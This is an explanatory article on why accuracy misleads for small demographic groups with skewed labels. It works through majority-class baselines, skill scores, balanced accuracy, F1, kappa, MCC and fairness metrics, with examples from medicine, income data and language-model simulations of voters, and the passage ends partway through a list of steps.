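# Label skew in small demographic groups: why accuracy misleads and what can be done

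## What label skew in a small group is and why accuracy hides it

A classifier is a statistical or machine-learning model that sorts cases into categories. Many classifiers give a yes-or-no answer about a person, such as whether a patient has a disease, whether a borrower will default, or whether someone earns above a certain income. Developers usually test such a model on people whose true answers they already know and report its accuracy, the share it got right. Accuracy is the dominant measure in the field. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) cites a meta-analysis in which about 97% of the reported results for classification rules were error rates, and the error rate is one minus accuracy.

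Accuracy misleads when nearly everyone in a demographic group has the same true answer. Suppose 95 of every 100 women over 80 do not have a certain disease. A model that answers "no" for every woman over 80 is then right 95% of the time but misses every woman who has the disease. If the group is also small, this failure barely lowers the model's overall score, and the test data contain so few patients that any score for the group is unreliable.

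### Terms and the accuracy identity

A *group* is a set of people who share a demographic attribute or a combination of attributes, such as women over 80. A *label* is the true answer for one person. The less common of the two labels in a group is the *rare label*. People who have it are *positives*, and the rest are *negatives*. The *base rate*, usually called prevalence in medicine, is the share of the group that is positive. *Label skew* means a base rate far from one half. A *cell* is all the people in one group who have the same label, so two groups and two labels make four cells.

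The *majority-class predictor* gives everyone the more common label. When positives are the minority, its accuracy is one minus their base rate. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that with 1% positives, this predictor reaches 99% accuracy but detects none of them.

Comparing a model's predictions with the true labels gives four counts, which together form the *confusion matrix*:

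- true positives (TP), the positives the model finds;
- false negatives (FN), the positives it misses;
- false positives (FP), or false alarms, the negatives it wrongly flags;
- true negatives (TN), the negatives it correctly leaves alone.

*Sensitivity* is the share of positives that the model finds, TP / (TP + FN). *Specificity* is the share of negatives that it leaves alone, TN / (TN + FP). Accuracy is (TP + TN) divided by the number of people. Since TP equals sensitivity times the number of positives, and TN equals specificity times the number of negatives, dividing by the size of the group gives

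accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity.

Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, and the base rate sets the weights. At a base rate of 50%, the two count equally. At 5%, sensitivity has a weight of 0.05 and specificity a weight of 0.95. As the base rate approaches zero, so does the weight on sensitivity, and accuracy approaches specificity. The table uses this formula to compare a model with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.90 to a model that always predicts the negative class.

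| Base rate | Accuracy, sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.90 | Accuracy, always "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.0% | 50.0% |
| 30% | 87.0% | 70.0% |
| 10% | 89.0% | 90.0% |
| 5% | 89.5% | 95.0% |
| 1% | 89.9% | 99.0% |

The model in the middle column performs equally well in every row, and its accuracy hardly changes. The accuracy of predicting "no" for everyone rises as the base rate falls, and it exceeds the model's once the base rate drops below one in nine.

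### A worked example

Suppose two candidate models for predicting an illness are tested on the same 10,000 people. Group A has 9,800 people, of whom 2,940 are positive, a base rate of 30%. Group B has 200 people, of whom 10 are positive, a base rate of 5%. Both models make the same predictions in group A, with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.90. In group B, the *always-no model* predicts "no" for all 200 people, while the *screening model* finds 8 of the 10 positives and raises 19 false alarms.

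| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, either model | 2,352 | 588 | 686 | 6,174 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 87.0% |
| Group B, always-no model | 0 | 10 | 0 | 190 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 95.0% |
| Group B, screening model | 8 | 2 | 19 | 171 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 89.5% |
| Everyone, always-no model | 2,352 | 598 | 686 | 6,364 | 0.797 | 0.903 | 87.16% |
| Everyone, screening model | 2,360 | 590 | 705 | 6,345 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 87.05% |

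In group B, the useless always-no model is 5.5 points more accurate than the useful screening model. By the identity, its zero sensitivity lowers its accuracy by 0.05 × 0.80, or 4 points, relative to the screening model, and its higher specificity (1.00 instead of 0.90) raises it by 0.95 × 0.10, or 9.5 points. The screening model is right about 8 people whom the always-no model gets wrong, and wrong about 19 whom the always-no model gets right.

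Meteorologists met this problem in the nineteenth century. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how Sergeant John Finley of the U.S. Army Signal Corps published the results of his experimental tornado forecasts in 1884. Of 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley's forecasts showed some skill, catching 28 of the 51 tornadoes with 72 false alarms, but they were less accurate than forecasts that would have caught none. Gilbert called the reasoning behind Finley's percentages a "serious fallacy" because it assumed that the rare event and the common one were equally hard to forecast.

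*SECURE-AI* (2026) describes a cough detector with an accuracy of 97.2% on a collection of sounds in which 2% are coughs. A detector that never reported a cough would have had an accuracy of 98%.

Ordinary training pushes models towards always predicting "no". In *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, Weiss and Provost (2003) trained classification trees on 26 data sets and compared errors on the two labels. In all 26, the trees misclassified the rare label more often than the common one, with average error rates of 41.4% and 10.1%. On a data set about abalone, where 8.7% of cases were positive, the trees missed 84.4% of the positives. Weiss and Provost attribute part of the gap to the accuracy identity, because a learning algorithm that maximises accuracy on skewed data loses less by missing a positive region than by flagging a negative one, so it tends to predict "no". Hand and colleagues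 show that this can happen without heavy skew. If between 45% and 49% of people are sick for every combination of recorded characteristics, the most accurate rule is to call everyone healthy.

In this example, accuracy also makes group B look better served than group A. The always-no model finds four in five of group A's positives and none of group B's, yet its accuracy is 87.0% in group A and 95.0% in group B. An auditor who compared only the accuracy figures would conclude that any unfairness ran against group A. The screening model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, but its accuracy is still 2.5 points higher in group B, because a larger share of group B's members are negatives and the model is better at classifying negatives.

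UCI Adult, one of the most heavily used data sets in research on algorithmic fairness, has skewed labels for Black people and women. It is drawn from a 1994 US Census survey and is used to train models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that a standard logistic regression reaches 85% accuracy overall, 91.4% on Black people and 92.7% on women. These higher figures are poor evidence that the model works well for either group, because nearly nine in ten people in each had the label "no". The income cut-off stood at the 88th percentile among Black people and the 89th among women, compared with the 76th in the whole population. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women were above the cut-off. In a worked example on the same data, *FairVis*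 (2019), a tool for comparing subgroups visually, showed higher accuracy for women but higher sensitivity and precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) for men.

Overall accuracy is even less useful as a warning. Across all 10,000 people, the always-no model scores 87.16% and the screening model 87.05%. The 0.11-point gap is the 5.5-point gap in group B multiplied by that group's 2% share of the test set. With results outside group B unchanged, a model that got all 200 people in the group right would score 87.26% overall, and one that got all 200 wrong would score 85.26%. Overall sensitivity does not help either, at 0.797 for the always-no model and 0.80 for the screening model. The difference between finding eight patients in group B and finding none appears only when someone computes sensitivity for group B alone.

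### Skew and small size are separate problems

Group B is small and its labels are skewed, and people often treat these as one problem. In the *FairVis* example, a hypothetical data scientist attributes one subgroup's low accuracy to its small size and skewed base rate together. The distinction matters because fixing one problem may not fix the other. *A Survey on Small Sample Imbalance Problem* (Zhao, Gui and colleagues, 2025) defines a small sample as a data set much smaller than the application normally requires, and imbalance as at least one class being much rarer than the others.

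Accuracy is unreliable under skew because it measures the wrong thing, though the number itself may be stable. If group B had 200,000 people and the same 5% base rate, the always-no model would still score 95%, and chance would not explain the score. Labels for women in UCI Adult are skewed even though women make up about a third of its 48,842 records, and their accuracy figure still makes the model look better than it is.

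Small size makes a measure unreliable by making it noisy. However well chosen the measure, a different sample of people from the same group would have given a different number. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) gives the standard result that the variance of a group's average score is the variance of the individual scores divided by the number of people in the group. Accuracy therefore varies from sample to sample even in a group of 200 with 100 positives, which has no skew. The problem is common in practice. When *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared two kinds of clinical model subgroup by subgroup, only 57 of 156 subgroups were large enough for an adequately powered comparison.

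In group B, the two problems make each other worse. The screening model's accuracy there is estimated from 200 people and, by the variance rule, has a standard error of about 2 points. Its sensitivity is estimated from only the 10 positives and has a standard error of about 13 points. Detecting one more or one fewer of those patients changes sensitivity by 10 points. An evaluator who rejects accuracy because it measures the wrong thing must therefore use a measure based on ten people. Confidence intervals quantify that uncertainty but do not remove it.

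Skew does not by itself make a model bad. *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) notes that even very high imbalance does little harm to a classifier when the two classes are well separated and the training set has enough examples of each. If the illness in the example showed clearly in the records, a model could find all ten positives in group B with no false positives, at any base rate. Accuracy on a skewed group makes it hard to tell that model from one that has learned nothing, because here they would score 100% and 95%.

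### When accuracy is good enough

According to Weiss and Provost, using accuracy assumes that false positives and false negatives are equally bad, and that the mix of labels in the target population is known and does not change. When both assumptions hold, accuracy is a reasonable summary even if the labels are skewed.

Accuracy counts a missed patient and a false alarm equally, so it favours the always-no model, which makes 10 mistakes in group B while the screening model makes 21. The screening model is better if a missed patient is more than 19/8, or about 2.4, times as bad as a false alarm, and in medicine the ratio is usually well above that. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians often use a threshold of 10% for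 advanced surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer they treat. If a missed patient counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the always-no model's mistakes in group B add up to 90 and the screening model's to 37.

The ovarian model also shows that accuracy can fall when a model improves. Its probabilities were too low for new patients. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected them, sensitivity at the 10% threshold rose, specificity fell, and accuracy got markedly worse. Correct probabilities reliably lead to higher accuracy only at a threshold of 0.5, which is the appropriate threshold when false positives and false negatives are equally harmful.

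*Optimal Decision Theory for Diagnostic Testing* defends accuracy weighted by prevalence as the natural goal for a diagnostic test, arguing that patients most need a correct classification. The argument has some force against judging a model by sensitivity alone, because a model that flagged all 200 people in group B would have perfect sensitivity but be wrong about 190 of them. But accuracy treats all errors as equally serious. Hand and colleagues contend that for most problems one kind of mistake is more serious than the other, and that seems right for an illness that a follow-up test can confirm or rule out.

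A model's accuracy depends on the mix of labels in the population it is tested on. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* (Grunau and Linn, 2018) describes an exercise test for heart disease with a sensitivity of about 60% and a specificity of about 91%. In the original study, 64.9% of the patients had the disease, and accuracy was 71.1%. The same test would be 89.4% accurate at a prevalence of 5% and 63.1% accurate at a prevalence of 90%. Similarly, the screening model would score 85% on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives from group B, but that figure would not describe its accuracy among the people it was meant to serve.

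## Checking a reported accuracy against the majority-class baseline

An accuracy figure for a group means little without the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of the majority-class predictor. To compute the baseline, an evaluator counts the people with each label in the group's test data and divides the larger count by the size of the group. In the running example, group A has 2,940 positives and 6,860 negatives, so its baseline is 70%. Group B has 10 positives and 190 negatives, so its baseline is 95%.

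Each group needs its own baseline. Across all 10,000 people the baseline is 70.5%, and both models beat it by more than 16 points, although one of them identifies none of the positives in group B. The baseline must also be calculated on the same people as the accuracy figure. If a developer tests the screening model on equal numbers of positives and negatives, its 85% accuracy should be compared with a baseline of 50%, not 95%.

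### The skill score

A *skill score* puts the comparison on a common scale:

skill = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A perfect model scores 1, the majority-class predictor scores 0, and a model that makes more mistakes than the majority-class predictor scores below 0.

| | Baseline | Accuracy | Skill score | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, either model | 70.0% | 87.0% | 0.57 | 0.80 |
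| Group B, always-no model | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Group B, screening model | 95.0% | 89.5% | −1.10 | 0.80 |

The screening model, which finds 8 of the 10 patients in group B, has by far the worst score in the table. Rewriting the formula in counts explains why. The model gets TP + TN people right and the majority-class predictor gets all TN + FP negatives right, so the difference between them is TP − FP. The majority-class predictor's mistakes are the positives, TP + FN. When positives are the minority, therefore,

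skill = (TP − FP) / (TP + FN).

The screening model scores (8 − 19) / 10, or −1.1. The score is above zero only when true positives outnumber false alarms, that is, when more than half of the people the model flags are positive. Many screening tests that don't meet this condition are still useful, because an inexpensive follow-up examination can clear the false alarms. Finley's tornado forecasts, with 28 hits, 72 false alarms and 51 tornadoes, score −0.86.

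The score also depends heavily on the base rate. It equals the sensitivity minus the product of the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) and the number of negatives per positive. Group B has 19 negatives per positive, which gives 0.80 − 0.10 × 19 = −1.1. Group A has about 2.3, which gives 0.57. The same sensitivity and specificity would score 0.70 in a group with equal numbers of positives and negatives. The gap between 0.57 and −1.1 therefore does not measure a difference in how well the screening model serves the two groups.

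A score of zero is also ambiguous, because a model that found 8 of group B's patients and raised 8 false alarms would score 0, just like the always-no model. The evaluator should also count how many people the model flags in the group. If accuracy sits at the baseline and the model flags almost nobody, the accuracy figure is uninformative. If the score is negative, the model makes more mistakes than the majority-class predictor, and whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Evaluators can use this check to spot uninformative accuracy figures, but not to rank models.

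Researchers have often skipped comparing a reported accuracy with that of always predicting the most common label. Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, cited a review of 517 papers about imbalanced data, 201 of which used accuracy as a measure. They also came across several papers whose proposed method was less accurate than this baseline. They declined to name those papers, but found bad evaluation practice at leading venues in medical imaging, network security and speaker recognition.

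### Income predictions for women and men

In the UCI Adult data, about 30% of men and 11% of women have the high-income label, so a model should be at least 70% accurate for men and 89% accurate for women before anyone credits it with learning something. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) includes confusion matrices by sex, so the model's accuracy for each group can be compared with that group's baseline. The table gives the results for the paper's ordinary model, without bias reduction.

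| | People | Positives | Baseline | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5,421 | 590 | 89.1% | 92.9% | 55% | 0.35 |
| Men | 10,860 | 3,256 | 70.0% | 82.6% | 63% | 0.42 |

The model is about 10 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, yet it misses 45% of the women who earn over $50,000 and 37% of the men who do. It beats the majority-class baseline for both sexes, but most of its 92.9% accuracy for women comes from how few of them earn that much.

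Zhang and colleagues then retrained the model to make it harder for a second model, the adversary, to predict a person's sex from the first model's prediction and the true label. Error rates for men and women came to within about a percentage point of each other, and overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. Among women, however, accuracy fell to 89.4%, barely above the baseline, while sensitivity stayed at 55%. The skill score for women dropped from 0.35 to 0.02. Here the drop reflects a real loss, because false alarms rose from 120 to 313 and the model found only two more high earners.

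### GPT-3 and the votes of Black Americans

About nine in ten or more Black American voters choose the Democratic presidential candidate, so a model can predict their votes very accurately from race alone. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby et al., 2022) tested whether the language model GPT-3 could stand in for survey respondents. For each voter it took from the American National Election Studies (ANES) survey, the paper gave GPT-3 a first-person description covering traits such as race, gender, age, ideology and party, then had it complete a sentence about whom that person had voted for. The paper compared whichever of the two main candidates GPT-3 gave the higher probability with the vote the respondent had reported.

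| Respondents | Agreement in 2012, 2016, 2020 | Tetrachoric correlation | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 | 0.71, 0.87, 0.81 | 0.31, 0.51, 0.49 |
| Hispanic | 0.86, 0.90, 0.83 | 0.86, 0.93, 0.88 | 0.63, 0.73, 0.63 |
| White | 0.82, 0.85, 0.89 | 0.87, 0.91, 0.94 | 0.64, 0.70, 0.78 |
| Strong partisans | 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.99, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.93, 0.95, 0.95 |

Of the three racial groups, Black respondents had the highest agreement and the lowest values on the other two measures in every election.

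The *tetrachoric correlation* treats a yes-or-no answer as the result of a hidden continuous quantity, here how strongly someone leans Republican. It assumes that the respondent's leaning and the model's version of it are both normally distributed, and that a vote changes from Democratic to Republican when the leaning passes a cut-off. The statistic is the correlation between the two hidden quantities that would produce the observed table of real and predicted votes. Because the cut-offs account for how lopsided the vote is, agreement that arises only because nearly everyone votes alike does not raise the correlation. *Cohen's kappa* has the same form as the skill score, but it replaces the majority baseline with the agreement expected by chance if the model's answers were unrelated to the real votes.

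GPT-3's predictions matched the 2012 votes of 97% of strong partisans and 97% of Black respondents, but kappa was 0.93 for the partisans and 0.31 for Black respondents. Strong partisans include committed voters of both parties, so predicting the same candidate every time would be wrong for many of them.

The low values for Black respondents are uncertain. Argyle and colleagues warn that the tetrachoric correlation and kappa perform poorly when more than 95% of cases fall in one cell of the table. Among strong Democrats, both measures were low even though the model and the respondents agreed almost completely.

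Among all respondents, 40% reported voting Republican in 2012, 48% in 2016 and 41% in 2020, so the baselines were 60%, 52% and 59%. GPT-3's agreement was far higher, at 85%, 87% and 89%. For Black voters nationally, Catalist's *College / Non-College Vote Choice By Race 2012* gives Democratic shares of the two-party vote that average about 96% in 2012, 94% in 2016 and 90% in 2020. GPT-3's agreement for this group was roughly 1, 2 and 4 points above those baselines.

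Those shares describe the national electorate, however, and the survey respondents may have voted differently. A second estimate uses the published agreement and kappa figures. If GPT-3 named the Republican about as often as Black respondents reported voting Republican, the baselines would be about 98%, 96% and 94%, and the model would be no more accurate than a majority-class predictor. It still did better in the way that matters here, because it identified some of the Black respondents who voted Republican. A model that always named the Democrat would identify none and have a kappa of exactly 0.

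Agreement among Black respondents fell from 0.97 to 0.94 over the three elections, while kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.49. Agreement probably fell largely because the vote became less lopsided. Ghitza and Robinson, analysts at Catalist, found that the Black vote swung 3 points towards Donald Trump between 2016 and 2020.

### Later simulations of survey respondents

Newer models still have this problem. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B predicted the votes of ANES respondents in the same three elections. In 2020 they matched 84.8% and 85.8% of individual votes, and the simulated Democratic share among Black respondents was within 1 point of the reported share. Among the 89 Native American respondents, it was nearly 14 points too high for both models. Claude's simulated Democratic share among men was 8 to 11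 points too low in every election.

A model can flag the correct share of a group without being right about individuals. A model that flagged 10 people in group B at random would match the group's base rate exactly, but would correctly identify 0.5 patients on average.

Overall accuracy barely changed even when results within groups changed a lot. When Qi and colleagues left race out of the descriptions, Claude's accuracy fell by half a point, but its predicted Democratic share among Black respondents dropped to 18.5 points below the reported share. An instruction to avoid under-representing the voter's racial or ethnic community raised the error for Native Americans in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points, while accuracy went from 84.7% to 85.0%. When Claude received only a person's race, it gave the same vote in all 20 repetitions for every racial group, which is what a majority-class predictor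 does for any group where that vote was the more common one.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar collapse on opinion questions. They gave GPT-4o 100 pairings of a question and a description of a person, 50 times each. For 57% of the pairings, the model gave the same answer every time. Real people who fit the same description disagree with each other. If 70% of them would say "agree", a model that always says "agree" is right 70% of the time but never represents the other 30%. When Jang and colleagues instead asked the model to state the whole distribution of answers in one reply, its distance from the real survey results fell from 0.46 to 0.22, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap.

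A comparison across whole questionnaires needs a different baseline. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) used one that draws each answer at random from those that real people in the same demographic group gave to that question, independently of the other answers. They measured how far real respondents were from the nearest simulated one, scaled so that a second sample of real people would score about 1. On the 2024 ANES, the random baseline scored 1.25 and six language models scored between 1.28 and 1.37, where higher is worse. The baseline had an advantage because the researchers built it from the same people they scored it against. Some models matched or beat it when they used larger versions, allowed more reasoning or supplied all of a respondent's earlier answers.

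### Diagnosis codes in hospital records

The majority-class baseline is less obvious when a task gives each person many labels at once. In *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models*, Jones, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained three language models to read hospital discharge summaries and assign any of the 100 most frequent diagnosis codes. They counted a prediction as accurate only if every code for the patient was right. The baseline for this measure gives every patient in a group that group's most common set of codes, which may be empty. Exact matches are easier for patients with few diagnoses.

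The table shows the results for the best of the three models, Clinical Longformer.

| Patients | Share of data | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 7.5% | 30.9% | 36.5% |
| Aged 90 and over | 3.3% | 5.3% | 70.6% |
| White, on Medicare | 31.2% | 6.9% | 67.2% |
| Asian, on Medicaid | 0.5% | 18.5% | 49.8% |
| Asian, other insurance | 1.9% | 22.9% | 51.7% |

Ranking these groups by accuracy nearly reverses their ranking by sensitivity. Accuracy is highest for the youngest adults, yet the model found barely a third of their diagnoses. Jones and colleagues suggest that the models predict fewer codes for young patients and that these patients have simpler records.

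Across groups defined by sex, age, ethnicity or insurance, Jones and colleagues found that the further a group's mix of diagnoses departed from that of all patients, the lower the sensitivity (a correlation of −0.79) and the higher the accuracy (0.71). Small size does not explain the pattern, since a group's share of the data had no significant correlation with any of their measures. The over-90s, for example, were a smaller group than the young adults but had the highest sensitivity of any age group.

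## Choosing metrics for yes-or-no predictions

The skill score can show when an accuracy figure is uninformative, but in group B it ranks the screening model far below the always-no model. Other metrics built from the same four counts rank the screening model higher. These metrics differ in how much weight they give to missed positives and false alarms, and several change with the base rate even when the model performs equally well.

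### Five metrics from four counts

- *Precision* is the share of flagged people who are positive, TP / (TP + FP). Medical papers call it positive predictive value.
- *Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. In counts, it is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).
- *Cohen's kappa*, the chance-corrected measure from the GPT-3 study, is (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is (positives × flagged + negatives × unflagged) / people².
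- The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the correlation between predictions and true labels when both are coded as 0 and 1. It equals (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √(positives × negatives × flagged × unflagged), and 0 means no association.

| Group B | Sensitivity | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Kappa | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-no model | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
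| Screening model | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The screening model flags 27 people, of whom 8 are ill, so its precision is 0.30. Flagging 27 people at random would have an expected accuracy of 82.9%. The model's accuracy is 89.5%, which is 39% of the way from 82.9% to 100%, so its kappa is 0.39.

The always-no model flags nobody, so its precision and MCC are both undefined (zero divided by zero), but software often reports a number anyway. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, found that the scikit-learn library returns 0 for both by default, and that one setting changes the precision to 1. A table of results by group could therefore show perfect precision for a group in which the model flagged nobody.

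F1 depends on which label counts as positive. If "healthy" were the positive label in group B, the always-no model would have an F1 of 0.97 and the screening model 0.94. *Weighted F1* averages the F1 scores of the two labels in proportion to how many people have each. It gives the always-no model 0.926 and the screening model 0.917, so, like accuracy, it ranks the always-no model higher. *Macro F1*, the unweighted average, gives the always-no model 0.49 and the screening model 0.69.

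In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy. He also warns that two different formulas are called macro F1, and their results can differ by as much as 0.5. Among 42 papers describing shared tasks in language processing, he judged that only 10.9% gave a sensible argument for their choice of metric.

### Which metrics change with the base rate

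In terms of the base rate,

precision = base rate × sensitivity / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)).

The screening model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 30%, a model with these values correctly flags 240 of 300 positives and raises 70 false alarms, so its precision is 0.77. At a base rate of 5%, it correctly flags 40 of 50 positives and raises 95 false alarms, so its precision drops to 0.30. The table repeats the calculation for the other metrics.

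| Base rate | Balanced accuracy | Precision | F1 | Kappa | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 30% (group A) | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 5% (group B) | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

This makes precision, F1, kappa and MCC poor tools for comparing groups whose base rates differ. The screening model finds 80% of the positives in both groups, yet its F1 is 0.79 in group A and 0.43 in group B. Differing base rates can also hide a real failure. If a model found only half of group A's positives, with specificity still at 0.90, its F1 there would be 0.58 and its precision 0.68, both higher than the screening model's in group B. Its MCC would be 0.44, about the same as the screening model's in group B.

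*Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper about choosing language models to grade text, recommends balanced accuracy over F1 for this reason. It also warns that when positives are rare, a few errors on the common label can change macro F1 drastically.

Opitz corrects the other metrics with *prevalence calibration*, which rescales the counts so that both labels have the same total weight. After calibration, F1 is 0.84 and kappa is 0.70 in both of the example's groups, while accuracy becomes balanced accuracy. The calibrated figures allow a fair comparison, but they apply to a hypothetical population in which half the people are ill. Calibrated precision in group B would be 0.89, though only 8 of the 27 people the model actually flags are ill.

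Balanced accuracy is stable across base rates only if sensitivity and specificity are. Baygin and colleagues caution that in real data a different base rate usually comes with a different mix of cases, such as milder or more advanced illness, some of which may be harder for the model to classify.

Within one group, the base rate is the same for every candidate model, so a difference in precision or F1 comes from the models. A clinic can also use precision to estimate how much follow-up work to expect. Twenty-seven examinations to find 8 patients may be acceptable, but at a base rate of one in 1,000, a model with the same balanced accuracy of 0.85 would require about 126 examinations to find one patient.

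The adversarial training on the Adult data described earlier shows why precision is worth reporting alongside sensitivity. Sensitivity for women did not change, but the extra false alarms cut precision from about 0.73 to 0.51.

Opitz estimates a model's precision in a new population by multiplying its known sensitivity by the expected base rate and dividing by the share of people the model flags there. If 10% of a new population were ill and the screening model, with a sensitivity of 0.80, flagged 17% of it, precision would be about 0.80 × 0.10 / 0.17, or 0.47. An old precision figure cannot be used to estimate sensitivity in a new population, which is a good reason to publish sensitivity for every group.

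### Fairness gaps that a useless model passes

Many fairness checks subtract one group's score from another's. *Equal opportunity* requires the same sensitivity in every group, and *equalised odds* requires the same specificity as well. A model that predicts "no" for everyone has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1 in every group, so it meets both requirements.

*Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model that always predicts the same label can have fairly high accuracy and no measured unfairness. The paper measures unfairness by the *difference of conditional accuracy*, which takes, for each label, the largest gap between groups in the share of people with that label whom the model classifies correctly, and then averages these gaps over the labels. In the Adult income data, 75.2% of people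 have the label "no", so a model that always predicts "no" gets 75.2% accuracy and a disparity of 0.

Jung and colleagues address this by averaging accuracy over the group-and-label cells, so that each cell counts equally. A model that predicts "no" for everyone then scores 50%. In the running example, ordinary balanced accuracy across all 10,000 people is 0.85 for both the screening model and the model that always predicts "no" for group B, because group B supplies only 10 of the 2,950 positives. Averaging over the four cells gives the screening model 0.85 and the always-no model 0.675.

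As Jung and colleagues acknowledge, giving each cell equal weight means the average can understate a loss of accuracy in the largest groups. In their version of the Adult dataset, the 1,669 high-earning women make up 3.7% of the data but a quarter of the score, so each of them counts about 13 times as much as a lower-earning man.

A developer can also close a gap by making the better-served group worse off. If the always-no model predicted "no" for group A as well, its gap in sensitivity would disappear, but 2,352 more patients would go undetected. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this *levelling down*. It traces the problem to the usual practice of choosing the model that maximises a measure such as accuracy, F1 or MCC while requiring equality between groups. A developer can meet that requirement by lowering the higher sensitivity instead of raising the lower one.

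In *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) proved that for some populations, no model with equal sensitivity in both groups (equal opportunity) is more accurate than giving everyone the same answer. In one of their examples, 65% of people are positive, so always saying "yes" is 65% accurate. The most accurate rule reaches 68.75%, but it finds all the positives in one group and only 36% in the other. No rule that equalises sensitivity does better than 65%. This conflict can arise only when people with identical records can have different outcomes, because if the records fully determine the label, a perfect model satisfies equal opportunity. Pinzón and colleagues also show that it does not arise in every uncertain population. The theorem is therefore a reason to check the sensitivities themselves rather than to give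 up on equal opportunity.

### Worst-group metrics

A *worst-group metric* is the lowest score that a model gets in any group. A model cannot improve it by doing worse in other groups, but a useless model scores badly only if the underlying metric and the groups are suitable. In the running example, worst-group accuracy is 87.0% for both models, because both are less accurate in group A than in group B. Worst-group balanced accuracy is 0.50 for the always-no model and 0.85 for the screening model. The lowest accuracy in any cell is 0 for the always-no model and 0.80 for the screening model.

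A method can narrow the gap between groups and still lower the worst group's score. On the Adult dataset, Jung and colleagues reported a disparity of 6.8 points and a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% for their baseline model. Their method, FairDRO, cut the disparity to 2.0 points, but worst-group accuracy fell to 75.6%. Another method, which trains for the worst cell, raised worst-group accuracy to 78.6% but only reduced the disparity to 6.2 points. An auditor's choice between the two methods would therefore depend on which measure they used.

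A worst-group score reflects only the lowest-scoring group, so improvements in other groups don't change it. With many small groups, the lowest score is also likely to be low partly because of chance in the test sample.

### Subtypes hidden within a label

Even a cell can be too coarse. Positive cases may include different forms of an illness, and a model may find the common form and miss the rare one. Balanced accuracy counts each positive case equally, so its sensitivity term mostly reflects performance on the common form.

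Bellinger, Corizzo and Japkowicz (2023), in *Performance Estimation bias in Class Imbalance with Minority Subconcepts*, measured this effect on 16 public data sets with many classes. They merged the larger classes into one common label and the smaller classes into one rare label, so they knew each example's subtype. They then shrank the rare label's subtypes, making each half the size of the one before, and trained a random forest (a combination of many decision trees). For each data set, they computed balanced accuracy on the full test set, with only the largest rare subtype as positives, and with only the smallest. Across data sets, the score on the full test set had a correlation of 0.97 with the score for the largest subtype and 0.56 with the score for the smallest.

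Their correction weights each positive in inverse proportion to the size of its subtype, so that every subtype has equal influence. This narrowed the difference between the two correlations but did not eliminate it. Common treatments for rare labels, such as duplicating positives in the training data, widened the difference for unweighted balanced accuracy. Bellinger and colleagues suspect that these treatments reinforce the imbalance among subtypes.

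The weights require the subtype of every person in the test set, which is rarely known. Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts*, propose a substitute called *predicted-weighted balanced accuracy*. It needs subtype labels only in the training data, and the evaluator computes it in four steps:

1. Train a second model to predict each person's subtype.
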